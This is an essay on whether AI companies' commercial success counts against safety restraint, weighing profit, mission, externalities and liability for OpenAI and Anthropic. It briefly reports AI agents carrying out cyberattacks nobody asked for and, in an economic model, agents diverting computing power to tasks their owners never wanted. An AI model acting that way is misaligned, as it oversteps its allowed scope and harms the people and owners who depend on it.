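# Should commercial success count against safety restraint in AI development?

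## What is the dispute about?

When people ask an AI company to slow down or stop for the sake of safety, a common reply is that the company is doing too well to hold back, or that its country needs it too much. The dispute over this argument from success centres on two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both build large AI models and sell access to them, both have chief executives who call for more caution in the industry, and investors value each at more than a trillion dollars.

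In its everyday form, the reply sounds like common sense: nobody walks away from a business growing this fast, and a company that did would soon lose its customers to rivals. The people who run the companies say this too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that if Anthropic stayed out of the contest it would "lose and stop existing as a company". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a more specific version in the prospectus that Anthropic filed for investors in October 2026. On his reading, Anthropic plans to use its AI to build better AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

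Written out, the argument is short:

1. The company is succeeding.
2. Restraint would cost the company that success.
3. Therefore the company should carry on.

Success in premise 1 means commercial success: revenue, market share, valuation and the ability to raise capital. Restraint means delaying, limiting or stopping the training or release of AI models for the sake of safety. Some people keep the form of the argument but replace commercial success with strategic importance, meaning that a state, an economy or one side in a technological rivalry depends on the company's continued work.

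As it stands, the argument is invalid. Its premises are about what is the case and its conclusion is about what the company should do. Consider a drug maker whose best-selling painkiller turns out to damage the liver. The drug maker is succeeding, and withdrawing the drug would cost it that success, yet few people would conclude that it should go on selling. So the argument needs a further premise, something like this:

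(G) The company's success is good for something, and that good outweighs what restraint would protect.

Most of the disagreement is about G. People who use the argument tend to leave G unstated, so they can easily switch from one version of it to another mid-conversation. Which versions a company can use depends partly on its stated purpose.

### The two companies

A company's stated purpose is the one its leaders say it has and its governing documents record. A mission is a stated purpose other than profit, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have one.

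In 2018 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published a Charter setting out its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" for this mission and that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that its first obligation is to act in humanity's interest. It would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this outcome. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Later sections call this promise the stop-and-assist commitment.

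Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its seven founders left OpenAI to start a company that would more clearly put safety first. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) traced the wording back to 2021, when it ended with "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither version mentions growth or revenue.

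On November 19, 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for roughly $81 billion. A private sale brought in $26 billion more, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. Dividing these values by the closing price gives about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the two reports probably counted different sets of shares.

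Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one, mainly because it rented computing power at short notice and at high prices. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, gives a much larger loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Most of that is an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into shares rose in value as the company did.

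OpenAI is still private and plans to go public in 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth has since stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was unchanged from two months earlier and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Investors seem untroubled. In early November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). But its losses are widening, and the Wall Street Journal judged that it "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

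Premise 1 is therefore true for both companies if success means sales and investor confidence. If success means profit, the premise is false for OpenAI and doubtful for Anthropic.

### Four readings of the missing premise

There are at least four things that a person might have in mind in holding that a company's success is good for something:

- Success as an end: it is good in itself for the people who own the company.
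- Success as a means: it helps the company to carry out its mission.
- Success as evidence: it shows that the product benefits people, or that the company is competent.
- Success as dependence: other people have come to rely on the company and would suffer if it stopped.

People value a means for what it brings about, and an end for itself. If a company values money as a means to its mission, it loses that reason for wanting the money when the money brings the mission no closer, or when the mission gets further away. An owner who simply wants to be richer doesn't have this problem, because a rising share price is enough. So anyone who defends a mission-driven company by pointing to its success needs to explain how the success serves the mission, and that explanation may be false.

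OpenAI's Charter argues that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, since advocacy alone would not be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as showing "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", so that rivals compete on safety too, a theory known as the race to the top. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further and claimed that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Legal experts who spoke to NPR expected the opposite effect, because a public company may find it harder to delay a risky model when the delay would hurt its share price.

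A company may value commercial success as a means while the people inside it value the same success as an end. NPR reports that each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and that the employees' combined equity is worth an estimated $232 billion. Outsiders therefore have a reason to want a clear explanation of how success would serve the company's goals, since the people best placed to explain it would gain from being believed. Their financial interest doesn't refute their arguments.

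A different argument treats commercial success as evidence of something else that matters. Success is quite good evidence that customers benefit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's filing that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, and that about 250 of them each brought more than $10 million. Organisations do not usually spend such sums on something useless. But safety concerns are largely about people who are not party to the sale, and revenue doesn't include their losses. Fast-growing sales also show skill at building and selling models, but not at keeping them under control, and Anthropic itself warned investors that there was "no assurance" its safeguards would "prove adequate".

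The evidence reading also has a structural weakness. If this year's sales are evidence that Claude is useful, they will remain evidence whether or not Anthropic trains a successor next spring, so the loss described in premise 2 is irrelevant to this reading. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add that the next model would bring further benefits and that waiting would forfeit them. That may well be true, but it is an argument from the benefits of AI, and it could be made for a company with no sales.

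The argument from dependence concerns harm to third parties, such as customers who have rebuilt their work around a model or suppliers with contracts. Customers' reliance on Anthropic seems to be deepening quickly. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention is about 900%, which means the same customers spend about nine times what they spent before. But Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, perhaps because competitors were cutting their prices. Customers who can shop around on price can switch to a competitor, so they depend on Anthropic less. The harm also depends on what the company stops doing. Switching off a model that hospitals use would harm them at once, while declining to train a new one would take away nothing they already have.

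### What a valuation can show, and what past spending cannot

A company's market valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and the share price is what buyers will pay for a claim on future profits. A high valuation is therefore evidence, though noisy, that people with money at stake expect large profits. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion around noon to $1.75 trillion at the close. An observer quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) attributed the swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be.

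A valuation is much worse evidence about safety. Suppose an investor thinks a company is worth V if all goes well, and puts the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything at q. An investor who cares only about expected returns would pay up to (1 − q)V. If q is 10%, the price falls by a tenth, which is less than the 13% that Anthropic's shares lost between the opening trade and the close on their first day. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Even a fall of a tenth probably overstates the effect. If the catastrophe would also destroy every other investment, moving the money elsewhere offers no protection, and the shares need not become cheaper relative to others. Investors could therefore value a company at a trillion dollars whether they think the danger is negligible or appalling.

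A cruder version of the argument is that stopping would waste the billions the company has already spent. Economists call such money a sunk cost. It is gone whether the company carries on or stops, so it cannot favour either choice, and only the future benefits and costs of each matter. In Anthropic's case there is little sunk money to appeal to anyway, because by Mowshowitz's count the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand.

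Anthropic's spending commitments are harder to assess. They total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months. Because these are future costs, they do not automatically drop out of the comparison. The part Anthropic must pay whether or not it chooses restraint does cancel, just as S does. But if Anthropic could pay only with revenue from growth that restraint would prevent, then restraint risks a default that would harm lenders and suppliers. Under the dependence reading, that risk is a legitimate consideration. Anthropic would have created it, however, by signing the contracts knowing that it might one day want to slow down.

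### How much restraint?

Premise 2 is vague until someone specifies the restraint. A mild form is a delayed release. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave NPR the example of holding a model back "for a couple of months to do extra tests". A company can also limit who may use a model, or stop training new ones for a time. More drastically, it can give up the race to a rival, as OpenAI promised to do under certain conditions, or, at the extreme, close. A two-month delay loses only some sales and perhaps some customers, so an argument that works against closing the company may not work at all against a delay. It therefore matters which of the two a speaker has proposed.

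Amodei's own proposal is among the milder ones. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei made the proposal in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In an interview quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Amodei compared the recent acceleration to a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour and can now do 200. That driver might choose to do 90, which is still 50% faster than before, and use the surplus for safety.

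How much restraint hurts a company commercially also depends on whether its rivals accept it too. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is right, premise 2 is false for restraint that all the leading companies share, and the argument from success applies only to a company acting alone. In the essay, Anthropic's unilateral commitment was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, while the limits on the rate of progress come in later steps that need other companies and governments. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace on its own, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge at the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure. In the remarks NPR quoted, he attached no condition about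 rivals to that pledge.

Some critics of the argument would also reject the word "outweighs" in premise G, because it implies that success and safety can be weighed against each other. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a judge who owns shares in one of the parties to a case must disregard that interest, however large it is. If a company's promise to put safety first works like the judge's duty, its valuation has no bearing on whether it should keep the promise. But a large enough success could in principle override the promise if it is an ordinary consideration.

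## If a company exists to make a profit, does its success justify carrying on?

A company that exists to make money can easily fill in premise G, the claim that its success is good for something, because success makes its owners richer and that is the company's purpose. Several leading AI developers are such companies. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, lists Alphabet and Microsoft as ordinary public companies, and Elon Musk's xAI as a standard corporation that had previously been a public benefit corporation for about a year.

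### Friedman's case for profit

The best-known defence of such companies is *A Friedman doctrine*, by the economist Milton Friedman (1970). Friedman argues that an executive works for the owners of the business and owes it to them to run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. If the executive spends company money on a wider social aim, shareholders pay for it through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. Those people could have given to the same cause themselves if they had wanted to. Friedman concludes that the executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which are government functions that nobody elected the executive to perform.

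One of Friedman's examples is close to AI safety. He argued that an executive who cuts pollution beyond what the law requires and what serves the company's interests is spending other people's money. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive who holds back a profitable model for six months when no law requires it. The shareholders lose six months of its revenue, and most of the benefit goes to strangers.

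Friedman also doubted that executives would know how to do good. One of his examples of a social cause was inflation, and skill at making and selling a product doesn't make anyone an expert on that. This objection is weaker for AI, because the people who build the models know more than almost anyone about what the models can do. But they have no special expertise in how much risk a society should accept, which also matters in deciding whether to hold back.

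Friedman says a company pursuing profit must obey the law and what he calls "ethical custom", and must compete "without deception or fraud". His argument therefore doesn't excuse a company that hides a dangerous test result from its customers, however much disclosure would cost. He also allows owners to set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital or a school, and its managers must then serve that purpose. He doesn't object to a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a cause, because the proprietor is spending their own money. His argument is about what managers owe to owners, and it leaves open whether the owners ought to want more money.

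A defence of carrying on needs two more claims. The first is that profit is a sign of benefit. Customers pay only for what they value at more than its price, so a profitable company is probably creating more value than it uses up. Customers may pay for safety as well. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, points out that billions of people board aeroplanes without worrying because the industry made flying safe, and that cybersecurity is now a $300 billion business. Ralston runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies, so he has a financial interest in this argument. Even so, he concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems.

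The other claim is that safety rules are the state's job. The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (2026), by Robert Armstrong, argues that companies pay for the harm they do to others only when someone forces them to, so citizens should force them. On this view, a company that obeys the law and builds as fast as it can is doing its part, and if the result is too dangerous, the legislature has failed.

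Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. His argument is much better than the remark that nobody walks away from a growing business. It gives the company a reason to carry on that even a worried member of the public might accept, provided that somebody else is looking after safety.

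### Losses that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) includes a simple model of one. Suppose an AI system leads to a security breach with probability p, and the breach costs the company L and outsiders e times L. The company counts an expected loss of pL, but the total expected loss is (1 + e)pL. If e is zero, the company bears the whole loss, so self-interest leads it to take the whole loss into account. If e is large, the company will still limit deployment somewhat to protect itself, but it may deploy more than would be best for society.

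For catastrophic risks from AI, e is probably very large. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise holds that developers keep the gains from frontier work while the costs of catastrophic risk stay out of their decisions about release and scaling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled the effect of competition in a supply chain where one company provides a language model and several others build products on it. Competition generally pushed the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider, a role that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play, could invest too little because it did not receive the full value of its safety work.

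Friedman's complaint about taxation also applies to externalities. He objected that a socially minded executive imposes costs on people who never agreed to them. A developer that exposes the public to a risk of catastrophe also acts without their agreement, and they can't escape the risk by selling shares. Friedman's defence of markets rests on the idea that in an ideal market "no individual can coerce any other", and that people who don't expect to benefit can stay out, which nobody can do in a global disaster. Friedman accepted that some matters need political decisions for this reason, so his argument supports an AI company only as far as those decisions have been made well. Armstrong's column, which is otherwise close to Friedman, calls for new rules on liability, which suggests that he thinks they haven't been made well.

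Limited liability makes the problem worse. Shareholders can lose what their shares are worth, but victims generally can't claim their houses and savings. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes the usual defence, that limited liability is a kind of subsidy to entrepreneurship that benefits society, and adds that other legal doctrines sometimes make the owners liable anyway. For most businesses, the subsidy costs the public little. But the owners of a company worth $1 trillion lose the same $1 trillion whether it does $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion, and the public bears the rest.

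A little algebra shows how this affects a decision. Let V be the value of the company, G the extra profit from going ahead, and q the probability of a disaster that bankrupts the company. The owners expect to gain if

(1 − q)G > qV.

This condition does not include the harm to the public. Once that harm exceeds V, any further increase gives the owners no additional financial reason to stop.

However, the same condition also favours success in one respect. A more valuable company has a larger V, so its owners have more to lose, and it can compensate more victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while Trout thought it might well bankrupt the start-ups. Anthropic has since raised enough money that this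 concern no longer applies to it.

This benefit stops well short of the worst cases. No company could pay for a disaster costing tens of trillions of dollars, and Trout notes that existential risks cannot be insured commercially. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. Trout guessed that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout considered the race for market share more important.

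### What do the owners actually want?

Friedman tells managers to do what the owners want, which he assumes is usually to make money. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) agrees that managers should follow the owners' wishes but disputes that assumption. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some of them pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution might well want a company they own to do the same. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to serve their shareholders' welfare, which includes shareholders' ethical concerns.

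Friedman would reply that the company should make the money and let shareholders give it away as they like. Hart and Zingales conclude that he is right only if the profit is separable from the damage or the government fully corrects for externalities. Their counterexample is a shop that sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who spend the profits on gun control may do less good than the shop would by not selling the magazines. An AI catastrophe must be among the least separable harms. Shareholders could spend their dividends on safety research, but that wouldn't help if the results came after the disaster.

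In their model, a company chooses between a clean and a dirty option. The dirty option earns more but does damage d to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (full concern), and votes for the clean option if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / d.

In the paper's example, the clean option earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 while doing $60 of damage. Only shareholders with λ above 5/6, who weigh harm to others almost as heavily as their own profit, vote clean. Catastrophic risk can lower that threshold. Suppose restraint costs $50 billion in profit and removes a 1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster. The expected loss avoided is $1 trillion, so anyone with λ above 5% should vote for restraint. Owners who vote to carry on must then care very little about other people or believe that the risk is much smaller. I would guess that their belief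 about the risk explains most of these votes.

Some evidence suggests that shareholders hold such preferences. Hart and Zingales's *The New Corporate Governance* describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of steps that may lower a company's market value. But a company with decent shareholders can still end up behaving badly. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy a clean company for more than its current value, planning to make it dirty. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't settle the outcome, so they all sell. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that American law now makes this kind of takeover difficult, though boards that believe they must maximise share value can cause the same drift without a bidder.

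Even selfish owners might want restraint if they are diversified. A pension fund that holds a slice of the whole economy loses money overall if one AI company adds $100 billion to its own value while destroying $1 trillion of value in other businesses. The fund's members also live in the world that the company puts at risk. This argument is weaker for founders, whose wealth is mostly in one company.

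It also faces a collective problem, which Pinter (2026) models in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks the owners never wanted. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Investors take this loss into account, but each treats its probability as fixed because one small firm barely changes it. As a result, they collectively build too much capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

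Pinter's result does not always hold. In an example with two sectors, extra AI capacity in one raises prices in the other, which draws the second sector's AI agents back to useful work, and the market builds too little capacity. Pinter's rough parameter values, which came from asking AI models, imply that common risk adds little to the problem for now. The assumption that no firm can change the risk fits a small business better than it fits Anthropic or OpenAI.

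Large developers have a different reason to ignore a danger they share. A company that expects its rival to go ahead regardless faces the same disaster whether or not it stops, so it considers only what it could win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the downside falls equally on all the players, and finds that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race. The fact that owners would suffer too is therefore poor evidence that they will be careful.

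### A duty that applies to everyone

Some critics think this focus on owners is misplaced. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, and a driver who jumped without asking would seriously wrong them. This would be true whether the driver worked for profit or for a charity.

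Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are far larger, and he did not ask the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint. GPT-5 came out soon afterwards without a catastrophe, but a driver who clears the gap has still been reckless. If there is a duty of this kind, it works like Raz's exclusionary reason, so the fare the driver would earn by arriving early doesn't count at all, even as a small consideration against restraint.

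It is hard to say how much risk is too much, because even crossing the street endangers other people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, since AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no threshold of his own, but he puts the current risk in double digits and thinks developers should have to show that it is small. He also warns against applying such a threshold to each release. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases. For comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

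If every person on Earth had a veto, no large project could go ahead, so Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. This brings him close to Friedman, who also wanted elected governments to settle such questions. But Friedman would let a company proceed until the law forbids it, while Häggström would have it wait until the public has agreed. Friedman's default seems reasonable for pollution that can be cleaned up after a law is passed, but it is much harder to defend when the harm is human extinction, because nobody would be left to regulate it.

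### Does competition make every developer a profit-maximiser?

If the duty applies to everyone, a company's purpose may matter less than it appears. A more cynical argument reaches the same conclusion. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, which come from investors who want a high return. A company that gives up profit for safety will find it harder to pay for the next model and will fall behind. Only profit-maximisers will stay at the frontier, whatever purpose is written in their charters. Armstrong draws this conclusion in his column, arguing that investors will push out executives who are too cautious and that "profit will win every time" when it conflicts with a company's principles.

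Pressure also comes from people and companies other than shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) blames "superstakeholders", meaning employees with equity and the large technology companies that supply money and computing power. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), Luigi Zingales asked why new investors wanted to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI when early investors could already earn up to 100 times their money. The only explanation he could think of was that the nonprofit's control gets in investors' way only when it blocks something profitable that is bad for humanity.

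But "every time" is too strong. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the same board nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, apparently in part over safety. No board devoted to profit would have done that. Investors have since invested enormous sums in both OpenAI and Anthropic, knowing that each had people with some power to put the mission first. Competition for capital probably pushes every developer towards profit without making them all the same.

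Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, asks whether it might be better to treat AI companies openly as profit-maximisers. The government would make them pay for the harm they cause, through liability and compulsory insurance, and would subsidise innovation separately if it wanted more. The alternative is to treat them as public-interest bodies and spare them that expense, on the grounds that they capture only part of the value they create. Nottingham worries that a company can then "plead mission to dodge liability", so that the public subsidises its risks without anyone stating the amount. If the liability and the subsidy were explicit, people could at least debate the figures.

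Nottingham doubts this, because fewer than 100 people may have the skill to lead the most advanced research and many of them care about things other than money. Assuming that companies seek only profit may therefore predict their behaviour badly. A reader replied that a company's purpose shouldn't decide its liability, since either the company or the public must pay for an accident. The reader added that even the largest insurers are avoiding this market. Liability also does little about a disaster that leaves no courts to enforce it. Trout's answer is for the government to act as insurer of last resort and charge developers in advance according to their risk, much like a tax.

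Under a scheme like that, a developer that still made money after paying for the risks it created would have some evidence to show outsiders that its work was worth those risks. Today's profits and valuations leave most of the risks out. They give shareholders a reason to oppose a pause, and competition for capital may explain why managers listen to them. But they give people who own no shares no reason to accept the same danger. An ordinary company can at best offer those people Friedman's assurance that an elected government has set the limits, and it can't honestly offer that if it lobbies to keep those limits weak.

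## If a company exists for a mission, when does its success still count?

A company that says it exists for a mission can't justify itself by making its owners richer. Its success is a reason to carry on only as far as it serves that mission. Anthropic accepts this in principle. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 to set out how its models should behave, calls commercial success "central to our mission" because success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models (the most capable ones of the day) and have more impact beyond its own products.

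Calling commercial success "central" to a mission doesn't specify how much of it the mission needs. Fuel is central to a lifeboat charity's mission because its boats can't launch without it, but a second full tank may save nobody. Restraint would seldom take away all of a company's commercial success, so what matters is how much losing part of it would harm the mission.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model. Delaying the release would cost the company $20 billion and make a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of harm 0.1 percentage points less likely.

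Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so the cut is worth at most $1 billion to them (0.1% of $1 trillion). If they care only about returns, they won't pay $20 billion for it, and they will want the company to continue. But humanity could lose the full $100 trillion, so to a company whose mission is to benefit humanity, the same cut is worth $100 billion.

The $20 billion matters to the mission only through its effects, since customers who would have paid it to the company can spend it on something else. Suppose the delay also postpones $30 billion of public benefits, such as medical research that the model would have sped up, and we count those benefits as lost altogether. The delay still does $70 billion more good than harm. Now suppose the company also loses influence over its rivals, who become less careful as a result. The delay becomes a mistake only if this raises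 the risk from rivals by more than 0.07 percentage points, because 0.07% of $100 trillion is $70 billion.

In symbols, let Δ be the cut in the probability of catastrophe, H the harm, B the public benefits lost, and r the extra risk from rivals. The mission favours delay if

Δ − B/H > r.

This condition does not include the company's own loss, so someone who thinks that success matters to the mission has to argue about r or B.

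Suppose the company's influence as a whole lowers the risk from rivals by x, and the delay reduces that influence by a fraction f. Then r = fx. The $20 billion is 2% of the company's value. If influence falls in proportion, f is 2%, and the delay is a mistake only if x is above 3.5 percentage points, which would be a very large benefit from one company's example. But if the delay lets a rival take the lead, and the company therefore loses half its influence, the delay is a mistake if x is above just 0.14 points.

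So a lot depends on whether a company's influence declines gently or drops sharply once it is no longer first. Anthropic has suggested both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. A month later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in a footnote that his strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, but "just doesn’t work quite as powerfully". If the footnote is right, f is fairly small and a short delay loses little influence.

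Commercial success justifies carrying on only if the company uses it to improve safety and the result is better than what would have happened otherwise. There also has to be a point at which the company would stop. If no evidence could show that success no longer served the mission, the company would be treating success as an end in itself.

### Money and models for safety research

Experiments on large AI models are expensive, and some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable ones. A company that sells such models can pay for the research and has the models to study. In his September essay, Amodei explains why he thought slowing down in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents, or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) felt to him like studying human psychology by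 experimenting on bacteria.

He thinks the position has since changed completely, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If that's true, Anthropic can start a good deal of safety research without training a more capable model. Amodei comes close to this conclusion himself. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The research link is therefore a good defence of having reached the frontier, but a much weaker defence of advancing it.

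A defender could reply that findings about current models may not hold for future ones. This worry is reasonable, but it will be just as reasonable after each new model, so a company can't use it alone to decide when to train and when to wait.

How much of the money goes to safety also matters. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but he gives no figure. Calvin lists some of the other uses: deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy use of computing power inside the company to speed up AI research. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and predate the call for pacing. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the spending makes anyone safer.

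Suppose a company puts 20 cents of each extra dollar into safety and 80 cents into capabilities. The dollar helps if the safety work keeps up with the new capabilities, and 20 cents might be plenty or far too little for that. In September, Amodei thought safety work was falling behind across the industry, which is why he proposed pacing. If he is right, another dollar of growth, split the usual way, probably widens the gap.

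A company can also use a lead over its rivals to improve safety. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for six months to work on alignment without falling behind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to do something like this: race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. That would be a good reason to want to be first. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead at that point to be less than a month, which isn't long to solve problems that have occupied researchers for years. A company can also use a given lead only once. Anyone who defends racing on these grounds already accepts that the company should stop, and disputes only the timing.

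### Influence on the law

Legislators listen to large companies. CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy as deeply flawed, but says one of the best points in its favour is that commercial success helps the company influence policy. Amodei's main example, in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, is SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. He says Anthropic played a key role in passing it when regulating AI was unpopular and supporting it was politically risky for the company. He also says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

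This kind of influence serves the mission only if the company uses it to support laws that make AI safer, including laws that cost it money. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and did not include everything it would eventually like to see. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this explanation unsatisfactory. He thought the draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some respects and weaker in others, and he was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin complained that the draft also seemed to make it very hard for the federal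 government to block a dangerous system.

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better too. By November his position was clearer. His second essay on pacing proposes legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly agrees with in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

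The timing suggests that the critics changed Anthropic's position, although Amodei may have held these views all along. Either way, Anthropic's success helped it both to strengthen a law in California and to circulate a much more doubtful draft in Washington. Its influence is a reason to carry on only to the extent that Anthropic has used it well.

Restraint might even increase a company's influence. A senator has some reason to discount a warning that AI is dangerous when it comes from a company selling AI as fast as possible. The same warning would be more convincing from a company that had just given up $20 billion because of the danger. If so, the delay in the worked example would lower the risk from rivals, and r would be negative.

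### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument is the race to the top, in which a successful company changes how its rivals behave. In the November essay, he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to make other companies adopt them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

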